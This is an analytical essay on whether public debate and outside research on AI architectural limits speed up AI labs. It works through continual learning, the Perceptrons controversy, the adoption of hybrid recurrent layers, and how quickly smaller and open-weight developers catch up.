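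Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, that a certain problem is the main obstacle to progress. If each post raises the odds by a twentieth, 60 posts multiply them by 1.05⁶⁰, or about 18.7, which brings the researcher's estimate to about 50%. That is reasonable only if every post contributes separate evidence. If all 60 repeat one popular essay, they should count for little more than the essay alone. The LessWrong writer expected these small updates to move people roughly toward the truth but accepted that fashion could distort them.

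People at labs follow public discussion. French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in 2025 that someone at the company would probably read and consider any viral post about it, according to TechSpot's *Former OpenAI staffer reveals culture of secrecy, speed, and X obsession*. A friend of his joked that OpenAI "runs on twitter vibes." But a company may watch social media mainly to learn what customers think of its products, so these remarks don't show that posts affect its choice of research.

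### Twenty problems and one debate

Suppose a lab has 100 researchers and 20 known problems, with five people on each. One problem matters far more than the rest, and solving it takes 15 person-years, so its team needs three years. The lab learns nothing new from a public debate, but the debate convinces it to double that team, taking the five extra people evenly from the other 19 problems. The ten researchers then solve the problem in 18 months instead of three years.

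If the debate draws people to one of the other problems instead, the five who move come from all the remaining teams, including the one working on the important problem. That team shrinks to about 4.74 people on average and needs 38 months. The delay is much longer if the fashionable problem resembles the important one and attracts the same specialists. If two of the team's five members leave, the work takes five years.

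| Problem the debate picks | Researchers left on the important problem | Time to solve it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 36 months |
| The important one | 10 | 18 months |
| Another, with staff from every team | 4.74 | 38 months |
| Another, with two people from the important team | 3 | 60 months |

If a debate's focus were random and it drew staff evenly, it would land on the important problem once in 20 times. On average, it would delay the lab's finishing date by one month (0.05 × 18 − 0.95 × 2 = −1). To speed the lab up on average, the debate would have to focus on the important problem more than 10% of the time, which is more than twice as often as chance. That isn't a high standard for informed people, but being informed doesn't guarantee that they meet it.

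The example exaggerates the gain, because doubling a team rarely halves the time it needs. If a team's speed grew only with the square root of its size, the right choice would save about ten and a half months. The lab might also have already put more people on the important problem. In that case, following the debate would help the lab less if the debate was right and set it back more if it was wrong.

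### Models that can't keep what they learn

Continual learning is a good test because the LessWrong writer suggested that public discussion might have pushed labs to work on it. It means acquiring new knowledge and skills over time without losing old ones. A language model can pick up a user's preferences during a conversation because attention gives it access to the earlier text. But its parameters don't change, so the next conversation starts from the same point. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep their old memories but can't form new ones.

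Developers could keep training the model while it is in use, but new training tends to damage what it has already learned. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it can happen in a network with only two parameters. Suppose the network multiplies its two inputs by w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. It has learned w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1, so it correctly outputs 2 when the inputs are 1 and 1. The developer now trains it only on a new example, in which inputs of 1 and 0 should give 3. Training raises w₁ to 3 but leaves w₂ at 1, because the second input is zero. The network gets the new example right, but its output for the old one is now 4. Values of 3 and −1 would have satisfied both examples, and training on the two together would have found them.

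Developers therefore mix old data with new, or work around the problem. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an overview of the field, describes several such methods. A developer can freeze the model and train a small set of added parameters, known as an adapter, which works for small updates but not for large new skills. Chatbots can store notes about a user in a separate database and look them up later. Some models can read one or two million tokens at once.

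### What came before the debate

On 2 June 2025 Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, published an essay calling the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem." He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce the show. They were moderately good at tasks such as tidying transcripts, but they didn't improve with practice as a human editor would. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by dismissing each student after one attempt and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as people by 2032.

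The essay became the most popular post on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. It suits this test because it offered labs no method. Patel, who is not an AI researcher, saw no obvious way to add continual learning to existing models. If the essay sped up the labs' work, it probably did so by drawing attention to the problem.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By about 1990 | Researchers observe catastrophic forgetting in very small networks |
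| 2022 | An academic lab describes sleep-inspired methods of preventing it |
| 31 December 2024 | Google researchers release a design whose memory keeps learning during use |
| 15 May 2025 | Deadline for the conference that accepted Google's next paper on the subject |
| 2 June 2025 | Patel publishes the essay |
| September 2025 | A version of Google's paper on a "sleep" phase appears online |
| 7 November 2025 | Google announces the paper accepted by the conference |
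| 27 October 2026 | Google announces the sleep method on its blog |

Much of the technical work came before the essay. In *The Computer Scientist Challenging AI to Learn Better* (Quanta Magazine, 2022), a researcher describes replay, which mixes past experiences into new training. Some versions store the original examples, some store compressed copies, and some use a network to generate imitations. The method is inspired by how the brain reactivates the day's memories during sleep.

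Google's first design in the table came out of research on recurrent layers. DeltaNet, the layer that Grazzi's group repaired, files a value v under a key k with strength b, and its update can also take this form:

S_new = S_old − b (S_old k − v) kᵀ

The bracket is the difference between the value the memory holds under that key and the value the new token supplies, so the layer corrects its memory more when the new information is more surprising. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) replaced the table of numbers with a small neural network that trains itself in a similar way as it reads. It also carried each surprise over to the tokens that follow, because the details after a startling event may matter too. The paper presented this as a long-term memory for very long texts, and it handled more than two million tokens. It was meant to address attention's computing demands and limited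 reach, which labs had worried about for years.

The follow-up paper, on what Google calls Nested Learning, dealt with continual learning directly. Its model, Hope, has memory blocks that update at different rates. The fast blocks absorb recent information and the slow ones protect older knowledge. Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025), in *Introducing Nested Learning*, presented the approach as a way to reduce or avoid catastrophic forgetting. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, whose *Call For Papers 2025* (2025) set a 15 May deadline for full papers, so the team had presumably submitted it at least 18 days before Patel's essay. The final version wasn't due until 23 October, so the team could have added the abstract's emphasis on how models can "continually learn" (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues) after the debate took off, but not the main design.

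Given the timing, the essay could more easily have influenced the sleep paper, a version of which was online less than four months later. In the first of the method's two stages, the model stops taking in new text, activates some unused parameters and trains them to reproduce what its faster memory has picked up. In the second, which the team calls dreaming, it generates practice material and trains on it. The paper builds on Nested Learning and on the neuroscience of sleep, and the first stage follows naturally from a design that already has fast and slow memory. The team would probably have reached something like it without the essay, though perhaps not as soon.

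June 2025 is also only a rough date for the start of the debate. *AI 2027*, a scenario published two months earlier and co-written by someone who replied to Patel's essay, describes developers retraining their models every week, and later every day, on what the models encounter at work. So the idea was already circulating among people who worry about fast progress.

### Looking for someone the debate moved

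No researcher at a frontier lab seems to have publicly credited Patel's essay, or the wider debate, with a decision to work on continual learning. That is weak evidence that the discussion had no influence, because people rarely keep track of why a problem began to seem important, and labs seldom explain how they assign staff.

Interest did grow. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference talk, mentions an "increased focus" on the subject in its abstract. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI who now runs another AI company, agreed with Patel about the problem on the podcast in November 2025. But improvements in the models could have increased both the debate and the research. Once models were good enough to do an hour's work, far more users would have noticed that they forgot it afterward.

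The most detailed public evidence about a lab comes from Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that continual learning was not as difficult as it seemed, according to Transformer. That was only about two months after the essay, so Anthropic had probably been studying the problem already. In February 2026, Patel pressed Amodei about continual learning in an interview for the Dwarkesh Podcast. Amodei replied that Anthropic was working on it and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two, but he thought that AI could get most of the way without it. One reason he gave was that a model can read a million tokens at once, which would take a person days or weeks. He added that unfamiliarity with a company's code was not one of the main complaints about Anthropic's coding agent. Amodei clearly knew Patel's argument by then, and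 it does not seem to have changed the company's priorities much.

Dan Biderman, a cofounder of Engram, a startup that works on memory and continual learning, describes the labs in much the same way. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, he says that they are all thinking about the subject but treat it as more of a product effort, and that they put most of their money and talent into larger models and more training. Biderman has a commercial reason to say that the labs are neglecting Engram's specialty. If he is right, though, the labs know about the limit and have put most of their people on other work. The LessWrong writer expected public discussion to matter in this situation, but by this account a long and prominent debate had not made the problem a top priority.

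The debate may have had more influence on startups. Engram trains a separate adapter for each team, so the model learns the team's documents and habits. When the interviewer asked what had motivated the founders, Biderman's cofounder Jessy Lin called continual learning one of the grand challenges in AI and added that "everybody's talking about it these days." Her answer comes closest to acknowledging that public discussion helped direct someone's work, though she mentioned the discussion second and may have meant only that the problem was important.

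Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), founded Oak Lab with a former student, Khurram Javed, to build agents that learn continuously from experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says that all learning is continual and that the field is odd for needing a special term for it. Sutton has worked on learning agents for decades, so the public debate can't have been the source of the idea, though it may have made investors more receptive to Oak Lab.

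### If continual learning is the wrong problem

Some experts, including Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo Hybrid, think the debate focuses on the wrong problem. Lambert called continual learning the "ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe," meaning a puzzle so attractive that researchers can't leave it alone. He expects larger versions of current systems to develop something indistinguishable from human learning anyway. If he's right, progress slows a little with every researcher the debate draws away from scaling.

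In a reply to Patel's essay, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that something other than an inability to learn on the job holds models back on most useful tasks. In software engineering, for example, they were often confused or bad at acting as agents. Greenblatt also thought that ordinary fine-tuning (further training on examples of a task) would probably solve Patel's transcript problem, and that nobody had turned it into an easy-to-use product because developers had simpler improvements to make first.

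Progress since then partly supports this view. In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described deployed models as "largely static." Yet since March, OpenAI's agents had doubled their success rate on two- to four-hour research tasks. Models evidently had a lot of room to improve without continual learning. But these gains don't show how much faster progress would have been with it, and learning on the job matters least for tasks that take a few hours. In August 2026, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel still held that AI can't do whole jobs as well as people if it has to rely on written notes from one session to the next.

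Public debate can also draw attention to the right problem but promote a weak solution. Nested Learning attracted crowds at NeurIPS, but Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the idea was already around and that the method was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less." The Hope models had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and their tests didn't show whether they could acquire new skills in real-world settings. Popular accounts of the sleep method were even less accurate. According to Search Engine Journal, the viral version was that Google's model makes itself smarter, but the team had tested a fixed design, with training rules set by people, on open models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. A lab's specialists would read the paper and correct the mistake, but an executive deciding where to add staff might have seen only the viral version.

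The example of the 20 problems is hard to apply here because nobody outside the labs knows how many people moved to continual learning or what they had been working on. The dates suggest that the debate didn't start Google's work, and Anthropic was probably studying the problem before the debate could have had much effect. The debate could still have enlarged either effort. But that would have sped up AI as a whole only if continual learning is a more important obstacle than whatever the additional researchers would otherwise have worked on, and Amodei, Lambert and Greenblatt all give reasons to doubt that it is.

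### AI agents as readers

Most posts get little human attention, but publishing an idea on an obscure blog may still be unsafe because a language model could find it there. The LessWrong writer worried that a lab could soon give a model a billion tokens of text and tell it to look for good ideas that people had missed. A model that reads a million tokens at a time could get through the text in a thousand batches, and a lab could run many copies in parallel.

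After finding posts, a lab still has to work out which ones are worth pursuing. Suppose an agent reads a million posts, of which 100 contain a valuable idea that nobody has followed up. It recognizes 90% of the good posts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The lab gets a list with 90 good ideas and about 10,000 bad ones, so fewer than one in a hundred is worth pursuing. If agents then run a small experiment on each, with the same error rates, 81 good ideas and about 100 bad ones remain, which a few engineers could check.

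Obscurity protects an idea mainly while testing it is expensive or unreliable. Testing an architecture often is, since a change can look useful in a small model and fail in a large one, or the reverse. Obscurity does much less to protect a theoretical claim that a computer can check.

No public example seems to exist of an agent finding a neglected post about architectural limits and a lab changing its models as a result. The closest evidence from 2026 is Epoch AI's test, in which the better agent apparently copied older methods it knew from training. So agents do reuse published research, but these methods were probably established, not overlooked. An agent that has read about an idea also may not be able to make it work. In that test, even the models that had probably seen the paper couldn't match it.

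Public debate may also influence which ideas agents test, much as it influences which ones people test. To shorten a list of 10,000 candidates, a lab could have its agents favor ideas that many people cite or discuss. If the lab instead told them to ignore popularity, an obscure post would have a better chance of getting attention than it has ever had with human readers.

Posts also stay online for years. The chance that a lab acts on a publication, a in the formula for expected time saved, may be close to zero for an obscure post today. An author who relies on that assumes a will stay low for as long as the idea remains useful. In 2028, an agent going through the archives could still give a lab a new idea from a 2026 post that no lab employee ever read.

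## How published results make a direction respectable

A researcher can think a direction is important and still refuse to work on it, because reviewers may reject the papers, funders may prefer something safer, and a doctoral student who spends three years on a method that never works may not find a job. Public discussion affects which problems people think about, but working on a problem is less risky when the field considers it respectable. Published results can reduce the risk by making a direction respectable. This is another way outside research might speed up AI, even if labs learn nothing from it sooner than they otherwise would.

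### Why a promising topic can be a bad bet

Suppose a student is choosing between improving transformers and studying an unusual alternative. A transformer project takes a year and has a 50% chance of working. If it works, it has an 80% chance of acceptance at a good conference, so the student can expect 0.4 papers a year. The alternative has a 40% chance of working, but the student would have to write the software first, so each project takes two years. Reviewers don't know the subject and accept only 40% of the projects that work. That comes to 0.08 papers a year (0.4 × 0.4 / 2). Even if the student values a paper on the alternative twice as much as one on transformers, transformers are still the better choice.

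Then another group publishes a working example with code and a standard test. Projects on the alternative now take one year, and reviewers accept 80% of those that work because they have something to compare the results with. The student can expect 0.32 papers a year, each worth twice as much as a transformer paper, and switches, perhaps without any change of opinion about the topic.

A lab benefits later, when more outsiders are looking for repairs and it can hire people who already know the method.

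### What happens to a topic after a prize

A scientific prize gives a topic prestige without adding technical results, so it offers a way to study reputation. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, examined 405 prizes awarded 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They linked each prize to the topics on which the winner had published at least ten papers, yielding 11,539 topics in 19 disciplines. They matched each topic with five others from the same discipline that had won no prize but had grown at a statistically indistinguishable rate in each of the ten years before the prize. They matched on six measures, including papers, citations and new scientists.

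The prizewinning topics pulled ahead the year after the prize and stayed ahead for at least ten years.

| Measure, ten years after the prize | Lead over matched topics |
|---|---|
| Papers | 40% |
| Citations | 33% |
| Scientists who kept working on the topic | 55% |
| New entrants | 37% |
| Highly cited scientists from the discipline | 47% |

Nearly half of the new entrants were at the start of their careers. Some scholars had expected a prize to slow a topic's growth because people would take it as a sign that the best work was over. Extra money doesn't seem to explain the growth. Among 2,853 topics with grants from the US National Institutes of Health, funding stayed level after the prize, and the topics still grew faster than their matches. But those grants came from only one funder, and 40% of prizewinning topics in the full sample did not outgrow their matches.

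Jin and colleagues rightly don't claim that the prizes caused the growth. Juries may pick topics that would have attracted more scientists anyway. For example, a breakthrough might convince experts that a topic is about to take off, and a jury might reward it two years later. Matching topics on past growth can't rule this out, because a recent breakthrough has had little time to affect the number of papers. Growth was greater after prizes for recent work, as one would expect if juries were choosing topics on the rise. Scientists who join a prizewinning topic may also leave one of the matched topics, which would widen the gap between the two and make the comparison overstate the gain to science as a whole.

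Even if the prize caused all the growth, the effect would be moderate. If 40% more papers meant discoveries came 40% faster, a result that would have taken outsiders ten months would take about seven. Prizes also bring publicity, so the study can't separate the effect of respectability from that of publicity.

### What *Perceptrons* proved

The best-known result on the limits of an AI architecture is famous for making a research direction less respectable. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to classify patterns. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what these networks could and could not do.

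The usual example is exclusive-or, or XOR, the task of saying whether exactly one of two inputs is on. An artificial neuron multiplies the inputs by weights w₁ and w₂, adds the results and fires if the total is greater than a threshold t. To compute XOR, it would have to meet four conditions:

- With both inputs off, it must not fire, so 0 ≤ t.
- With only the first input on, it must fire, so w₁ > t.
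- With only the second input on, it must fire, so w₂ > t.
- With both inputs on, it must not fire, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t ≥ t, so w₁ + w₂ > t. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no amount of training can find weights that work.

One extra neuron between the inputs and the output solves the problem. It fires only when both inputs are on, and then sends −2 to the output neuron. If the other weights are 1 and the output neuron's threshold is 0.5, the output neuron receives 1 and fires when only one input is on. When both are on, it receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and does not fire.

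XOR is parity for two inputs, and Minsky and Papert proved a more general result. They studied a perceptron with a layer of fixed detectors, each connected to some points of an image, and one trainable neuron that combined the detectors' outputs. It could compute parity only if at least one detector was connected to every point. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, reports that Rosenblatt's Mark 1 machine had a 400-point image and connected each detector to at most 40 points, so it couldn't have computed parity for the whole image. Judging whether a shape was all in one piece was also hard, and on an image of 100 by 100 points it required detectors connected to many hundreds of points each.

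The theorems covered only networks with one trainable layer. Researchers already knew that extra layers could remove the limits, but they had no good way to train them. The book's claim that extending perceptrons to more layers would be "sterile" was only an "intuitive judgement," and the book called for research to confirm or reject it.

Many people nevertheless took the book as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) writes that the book had demonstrated "something much less than this." He admits to "some hostility" behind the work and says that he and Minsky thought misleading applications were wasting money and effort. But he adds that more than half of the book reported surprising things perceptrons could do.

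### Whether the book caused the decline

Neural network research in the United States shrank, but much of the decline came before 1969. Olazaran, who interviewed many of the people involved, identifies three groups that could have answered the book. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had turned to signal processing for equipment such as antennas. The group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) had stopped working on neural networks when its funding ran out in 1966, and was building a robot. Rosenblatt was still working on perceptrons, but an official at the Office of Naval Research, his main funder, said he had failed to attract large grants well before the book appeared. Growth in American science funding had also slowed from about 1965, and military agencies increasingly wanted practical results.

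Despite the dates, Minsky and Papert may still be partly responsible, because many of their arguments were circulating by the mid-1960s. Charles Rosen of SRI recalled that his team spent a year and a half to two years getting money for the robot from ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Some of the people they had to persuade disliked perceptrons, so the team's past work counted against it even on a different project. Widrow told Olazaran that the book's proofs were "pretty much irrelevant" to the more sophisticated systems his group had built, but the group still didn't consider it practical to return to such a controversial field.

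Minsky and Papert's own accounts of how their book *Perceptrons* influenced the field are unreliable. In 1981, while neural networks were still out of favor, Minsky said that there had been thousands of papers on perceptrons and that the book had "put a stop to those." He thought it had been too thorough and left students nothing to do. In 1988, after neural networks had revived, Papert blamed the culture of AI for turning the book into a general verdict on neural networks.

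Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that this verdict prevailed because a rival approach was becoming established. Symbolic AI, which gives computers explicit symbols and rules to work with, had ARPA's support and privileged access to computers. A comparison with Britain supports this view. An official review of AI there in 1973 gave research on computer models of the brain as much attention as symbolic AI. The theorems were equally true in both countries, so they can't explain the difference. But Olazaran gives too little weight to the technical problem. Neural network researchers needed a way to train several layers and had not found one after years of trying.

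### When a limit result slows a field

The formula for time saved can't measure this kind of harm to a field, because under it, the worst a lab can do with a paper is ignore it. But a limit result can also persuade researchers to leave the field. Suppose 20 researchers need ten years, or 200 person-years, to learn how to train networks with several layers. A limit result shows them where the difficulty lies and saves a quarter of the work, so 150 person-years remain. If half the researchers leave, the other ten need 15 years. The field slows down whenever the share of researchers who leave exceeds the share of work saved.

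Backpropagation, a method for training neural networks with several layers, became widely known in the mid-1980s. Nobody knows how much sooner that would have happened without *Perceptrons*. Some researchers, especially in Europe and Japan, continued to work on neural networks through the 1970s, often in neuroscience or psychology departments, where the approach was still accepted.

Hardware may have mattered more. Papert notes that a network in the book that led the revival needed 2,232 training cycles to learn XOR. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research, thought it would have been pointless to build a large perceptron in the 1960s. A commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that special hardware for neural networks would have needed more silicon than anyone could afford. If so, researchers with a better training method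 in 1975 would have waited years for machines that could make much use of it.

The effect on AI as a whole also depends on what people work on after they leave an approach. When a paper shows a limit of a new approach, they tend to return to the established one. A paper that shows a limit of transformers could make the alternatives more attractive. A researcher who publishes in the hope of slowing AI down can't control which of these happens, because it depends on how other people read the result.

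### How hybrids became acceptable

In December 2023, Mamba and StripedHyena, two language models that replaced some or all of their attention layers, attracted a lot of interest, but it soon faded. In Interconnects, Lambert blames difficult training and poor software, but also says the models did less well when developers scaled them up. By March 2026 he thought hybrids, which replace only some attention layers, seemed to be "getting adopted everywhere at once."

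Models with recurrent layers are still a minority. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of model designs, lists 11 models from November 2026. Three have recurrent layers, and one of those is a fine-tuned version of an earlier Qwen model. The catalogue is one person's selection, so this share is only a rough guide. But a doctoral student who works on recurrent layers today can cite Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models in the world, as an example.

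Many of the parts came from published research. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that Moonshot published its recurrent layer, KDA, before using it in K3. A competitor then adopted KDA in GLM-5.3-Flash, where 34 of the 45 layers use it and the other 11 use a design from DeepSeek, according to 李 (2026) in *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone. But the Allen Institute's comparison of hybrids with transformers came too late to have started the trend.

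Better software can't have started the spread of hybrids either. In the same month that Lambert noted that spread, he called the open-source tools for new architectures "horrific." Moonshot wrote and released its own low-level programs to make KDA fast enough for training at full scale, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. The software still had plenty of room for improvement in October, when *ReplaySSM* (Dao, 2026) described a faster way to run hybrids. The usual software reads and rewrites a model's whole recurrent memory for every token. ReplaySSM keeps a short list of recent inputs and updates the memory only periodically, which made four hybrid models 20% to 47% faster when serving many users at once.

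Memory use explains the timing better. An AI agent collects web pages, code and error messages as it works, so the record that attention layers keep grows quickly. Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's MiMo models, points out in IT之家's *罗福莉官宣小米 MiMo-V3 采用全新架构，核心 HySparse 2 今日发布* that one short action by an agent can return a long text for the model to process. According to Raschka's gallery, the record for a text of about a million tokens takes up 35 gigabytes in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a hybrid, and 129 gigabytes in MiniMax's October model, which has attention in all 60 layers.

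But these costs don't favor recurrent layers in particular. Many developers chose sparse attention, which keeps a record of the whole text but consults only selected parts of it. MiniMax's M4, from December 2026, uses a version that cuts the record to a quarter of the size. Memory chips were scarce in China, and the company called them its biggest constraint, according to Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026). So the rising cost of processing long texts created demand for cheaper designs, and recurrent layers benefited because researchers had already shown that these layers worked well alongside attention.

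### Do labs need respectable ideas?

People who think outside research is replaceable can answer that respectability matters mainly to academics. A lab can train a model, measure the results and keep what works without a reviewer's approval.

MiniMax's decisions largely fit this description. The company built a hybrid in 2024, then returned to full attention for M2 after finding weaknesses in the hybrid's reasoning. In June 2026, it switched to sparse attention for M3 because the long texts used by agents took so much compute. Its account of M2 was also a public warning about hybrids from a company that had built one at full scale. It might have put off a doctoral student, but Moonshot went on to build its largest model as a hybrid.

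MiniMax's original decision to build a hybrid was harder to base on measurements. Zhong Yiran had worked since 2021 on linear attention, a type of recurrent layer, and had tested it in models of up to 15 billion parameters. By late 2023 Zhong was looking for a company that would try it in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, and had talked to others before MiniMax agreed. 李 reports that Zhong was almost certain of success but guessed that Yan Junjie, MiniMax's founder, saw the odds as about even. The project would use more than 80% of the company's research and development resources.

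MiniMax ran about 3,700 training experiments before it started on the full 456-billion-parameter model. A 15-billion-parameter model with only linear attention had come close to a transformer, but larger ones had trouble finding details in long texts, so the team added one layer of full attention after every seven linear ones. MiniMax could learn this only after it had taken linear attention seriously enough to pay for the tests, and Zhong's earlier results presumably helped persuade it to do so.

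A lab that can try an unusual design with 5% of its budget needs much less reassurance than one that must commit 80%, so respectability probably affects the richest labs less than it affected MiniMax. Their long trust in OpenAI's mistaken rule about model size suggests that it still affects them. They also hire people trained at universities, where few students will spend years on a method that can't get them a paper or a job. If a direction stays unrespectable for a decade, a lab that then wants to pursue it may have plenty of processors but very few people who know how to make it work.

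## Spread to smaller developers

In October 2025 the Russian search company Yandex introduced a language model built by training Qwen3, a Chinese model, on several trillion more tokens. Yandex built its next model, released in November 2026, from scratch. The project took about six months, according to the company's technical report, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026). Yandex used two Moonshot designs, the recurrent layer KDA and Attention Residuals, and a published training method called Muon. Without these methods, a frontier lab might have developed equivalents itself, but Yandex would probably have needed much longer.

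The argument that frontier labs would find the same results anyway doesn't account for smaller developers. If every frontier lab would soon have found a result and kept it secret, an outside paper saves those labs almost no time, but it may save smaller developers years.

### How long a smaller developer would wait

The same calculation of expected time saved works for any developer, but the inputs differ. A smaller developer is less likely to know about a limit already, so p is low. It has fewer researchers and processors to find the limit with, so m is long. It may also be more willing to act on a paper because it has fewer ideas of its own, though it will take longer to put the paper's findings to use.

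Suppose a smaller developer has a 10% chance of already knowing about the limit and a 40% chance of acting on a paper about it. Suppose also that it would need five years on average to find the limit alone and one year to use the published result. The expected saving is about 18 months, compared with 2.4 months for the frontier lab that would have needed three years to find the limit.

That figure holds only if the developer has no other way to learn of the result. If another outsider would publish the same thing after six months on average, an author who withholds the result delays the developer by only about 1.6 months. A leak from a frontier lab would have the same effect as a second paper. If no other outsider publishes but labs' secrets leak after 18 months on average, the saving falls from 18 months to about four.

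This reply therefore depends on how well labs keep secrets. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, conclude that labs' advances now reach other developers only through leaks, parallel discovery and people changing jobs. Smaller developers depend more on outside papers as labs publish less.

### Cheaper training for everyone

Pilz and colleagues also offer a simple model of what happens as training gets cheaper. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to label pictures in the standard ImageNet collection with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. Part of the fall came from better chips, which roughly doubled computing power per dollar every two years. The rest came from better methods, which halved the computing power required for image recognition every nine months.

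As costs fall, more developers can afford a given capability (the access effect). Each developer also gets a better model for the same money (the performance effect), so the richest are the first to reach capabilities that nobody had before.

Suppose three developers spend $810 million, $90 million and $10 million on training, and the cost of any given capability falls by two thirds each year.

| Year | Cost of the best capability from year 0 | Who can afford it | What $810 million buys, at year 0 prices |
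|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $810 million | The richest developer | $810 million of training |
| 2 | $90 million | The richest two | $7.3 billion |
| 4 | $10 million | All three | $66 billion |

The poorest developer has the original capability after four years, but by then the richest is far beyond it. In practice, the lead can grow because the richest developers also raise their spending. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later.

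In the model, everyone gets each improvement at once. The reply about smaller developers applies when some developers don't. Suppose the richest developer secretly uses a design that saves 35% of the training text, as Olmo Hybrid's does. Without that design, the $90 million developer needs about two years and five months to match the leader's current model. If an outsider publishes the design today, the wait falls to two years. The leader gains nothing, so the paper has an access effect but no performance effect at the frontier.

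Pilz and colleagues expect followers to catch up fully only where performance hits a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left the leaders little room to improve. Elsewhere they expect smaller companies to specialize, as Yandex did with Russian. Its model answered 86.5% of the questions on a test of Russian factual knowledge, compared with 83.2% for a DeepSeek model with more than three times as many parameters. On TriviaQA, an English trivia test, Yandex's model scored 79.0% and DeepSeek's scored 89.4%.

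### Three ways to keep up

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers three ways developers in their position might compete: inventing better methods, copying those of the leading labs, or training on the outputs of the labs' models. Epoch judges each by whether it helps poorer developers more than richer ones, since a method that doubles everyone's efficiency leaves a tenfold gap unchanged.

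A shortage of processors pushes smaller developers to economize and try risky ideas. DeepSeek, for example, devised a form of attention that needs much less memory. But new ideas need experiments, which take most of the larger labs' computing power, and those labs can run more of them. They also pay better, with early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for living costs. Epoch therefore doubts that poorer developers will out-invent the larger labs.

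A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length, several developers had their own within months. Seeing that something works can be enough to make others try seriously to build it. Copying still takes trial and error, though, and MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs. The labs can copy too, especially from developers that publish.

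These examples probably make architectural secrets look easier to copy than they are. Everyone could see that o1 reasoned at length before it answered, but a lab that changes its recurrent layers may reveal only a lower price or a faster response, and either could have many other explanations.

**Learning from outputs.** A developer can have a stronger model write many answers and then train its own model on them, which is called distillation. About 4 billion tokens are enough to transfer much of the reasoning ability of DeepSeek's R1, and Epoch reports that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Distillation works less well for smaller models. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME mathematics competition, while models trained on its answers scored 72.6% with 32 billion parameters and 28.9% with 1.5 billion. Labs can also keep their best models private. Epoch still considers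 distillation the most useful of the three, and guesses that it narrows a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it.

Outside research on architectural limits helps with the first two. By Epoch's test, a paper is of particular help to poorer developers if it contains what the labs already know, but not if its findings surprise everyone. So the reply that outside research helps smaller developers is strongest when the labs don't need that research.

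### How far behind open-weight models are

Most of the strongest models from developers outside the frontier labs are open-weight, so the lag between open-weight models and closed ones, whose parameters stay private, is a rough measure of how quickly the rest of the industry catches up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six when the open model's score had to be strictly higher. Epoch AI had previously found a lag of about three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

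Others use different tests. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, compares models' hacking skills. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla, the nonprofit that makes the Firefox browser and advocates open models. Mozilla's estimate is based on the length of tasks models can complete. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists newer results on hacking and on a test in which models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Sebastian Raschka, who also catalogues model designs, compares each open model's release date with the date when a closed model first reached the same score on a general index. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarizes Raschka's results as of December.

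| Measurement in 2026 | Gap |
|---|---|
| General ability, Epoch AI, January to May | 4 months |
| Hacking, AISI, July | 4 to 7 months |
| Task length, Mozilla, September | 4.4 months |
| Furniture assembly, Epoch AI, September | about 7 months |
| Hacking, Epoch AI, October | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on release, Raschka, November | 64 days |

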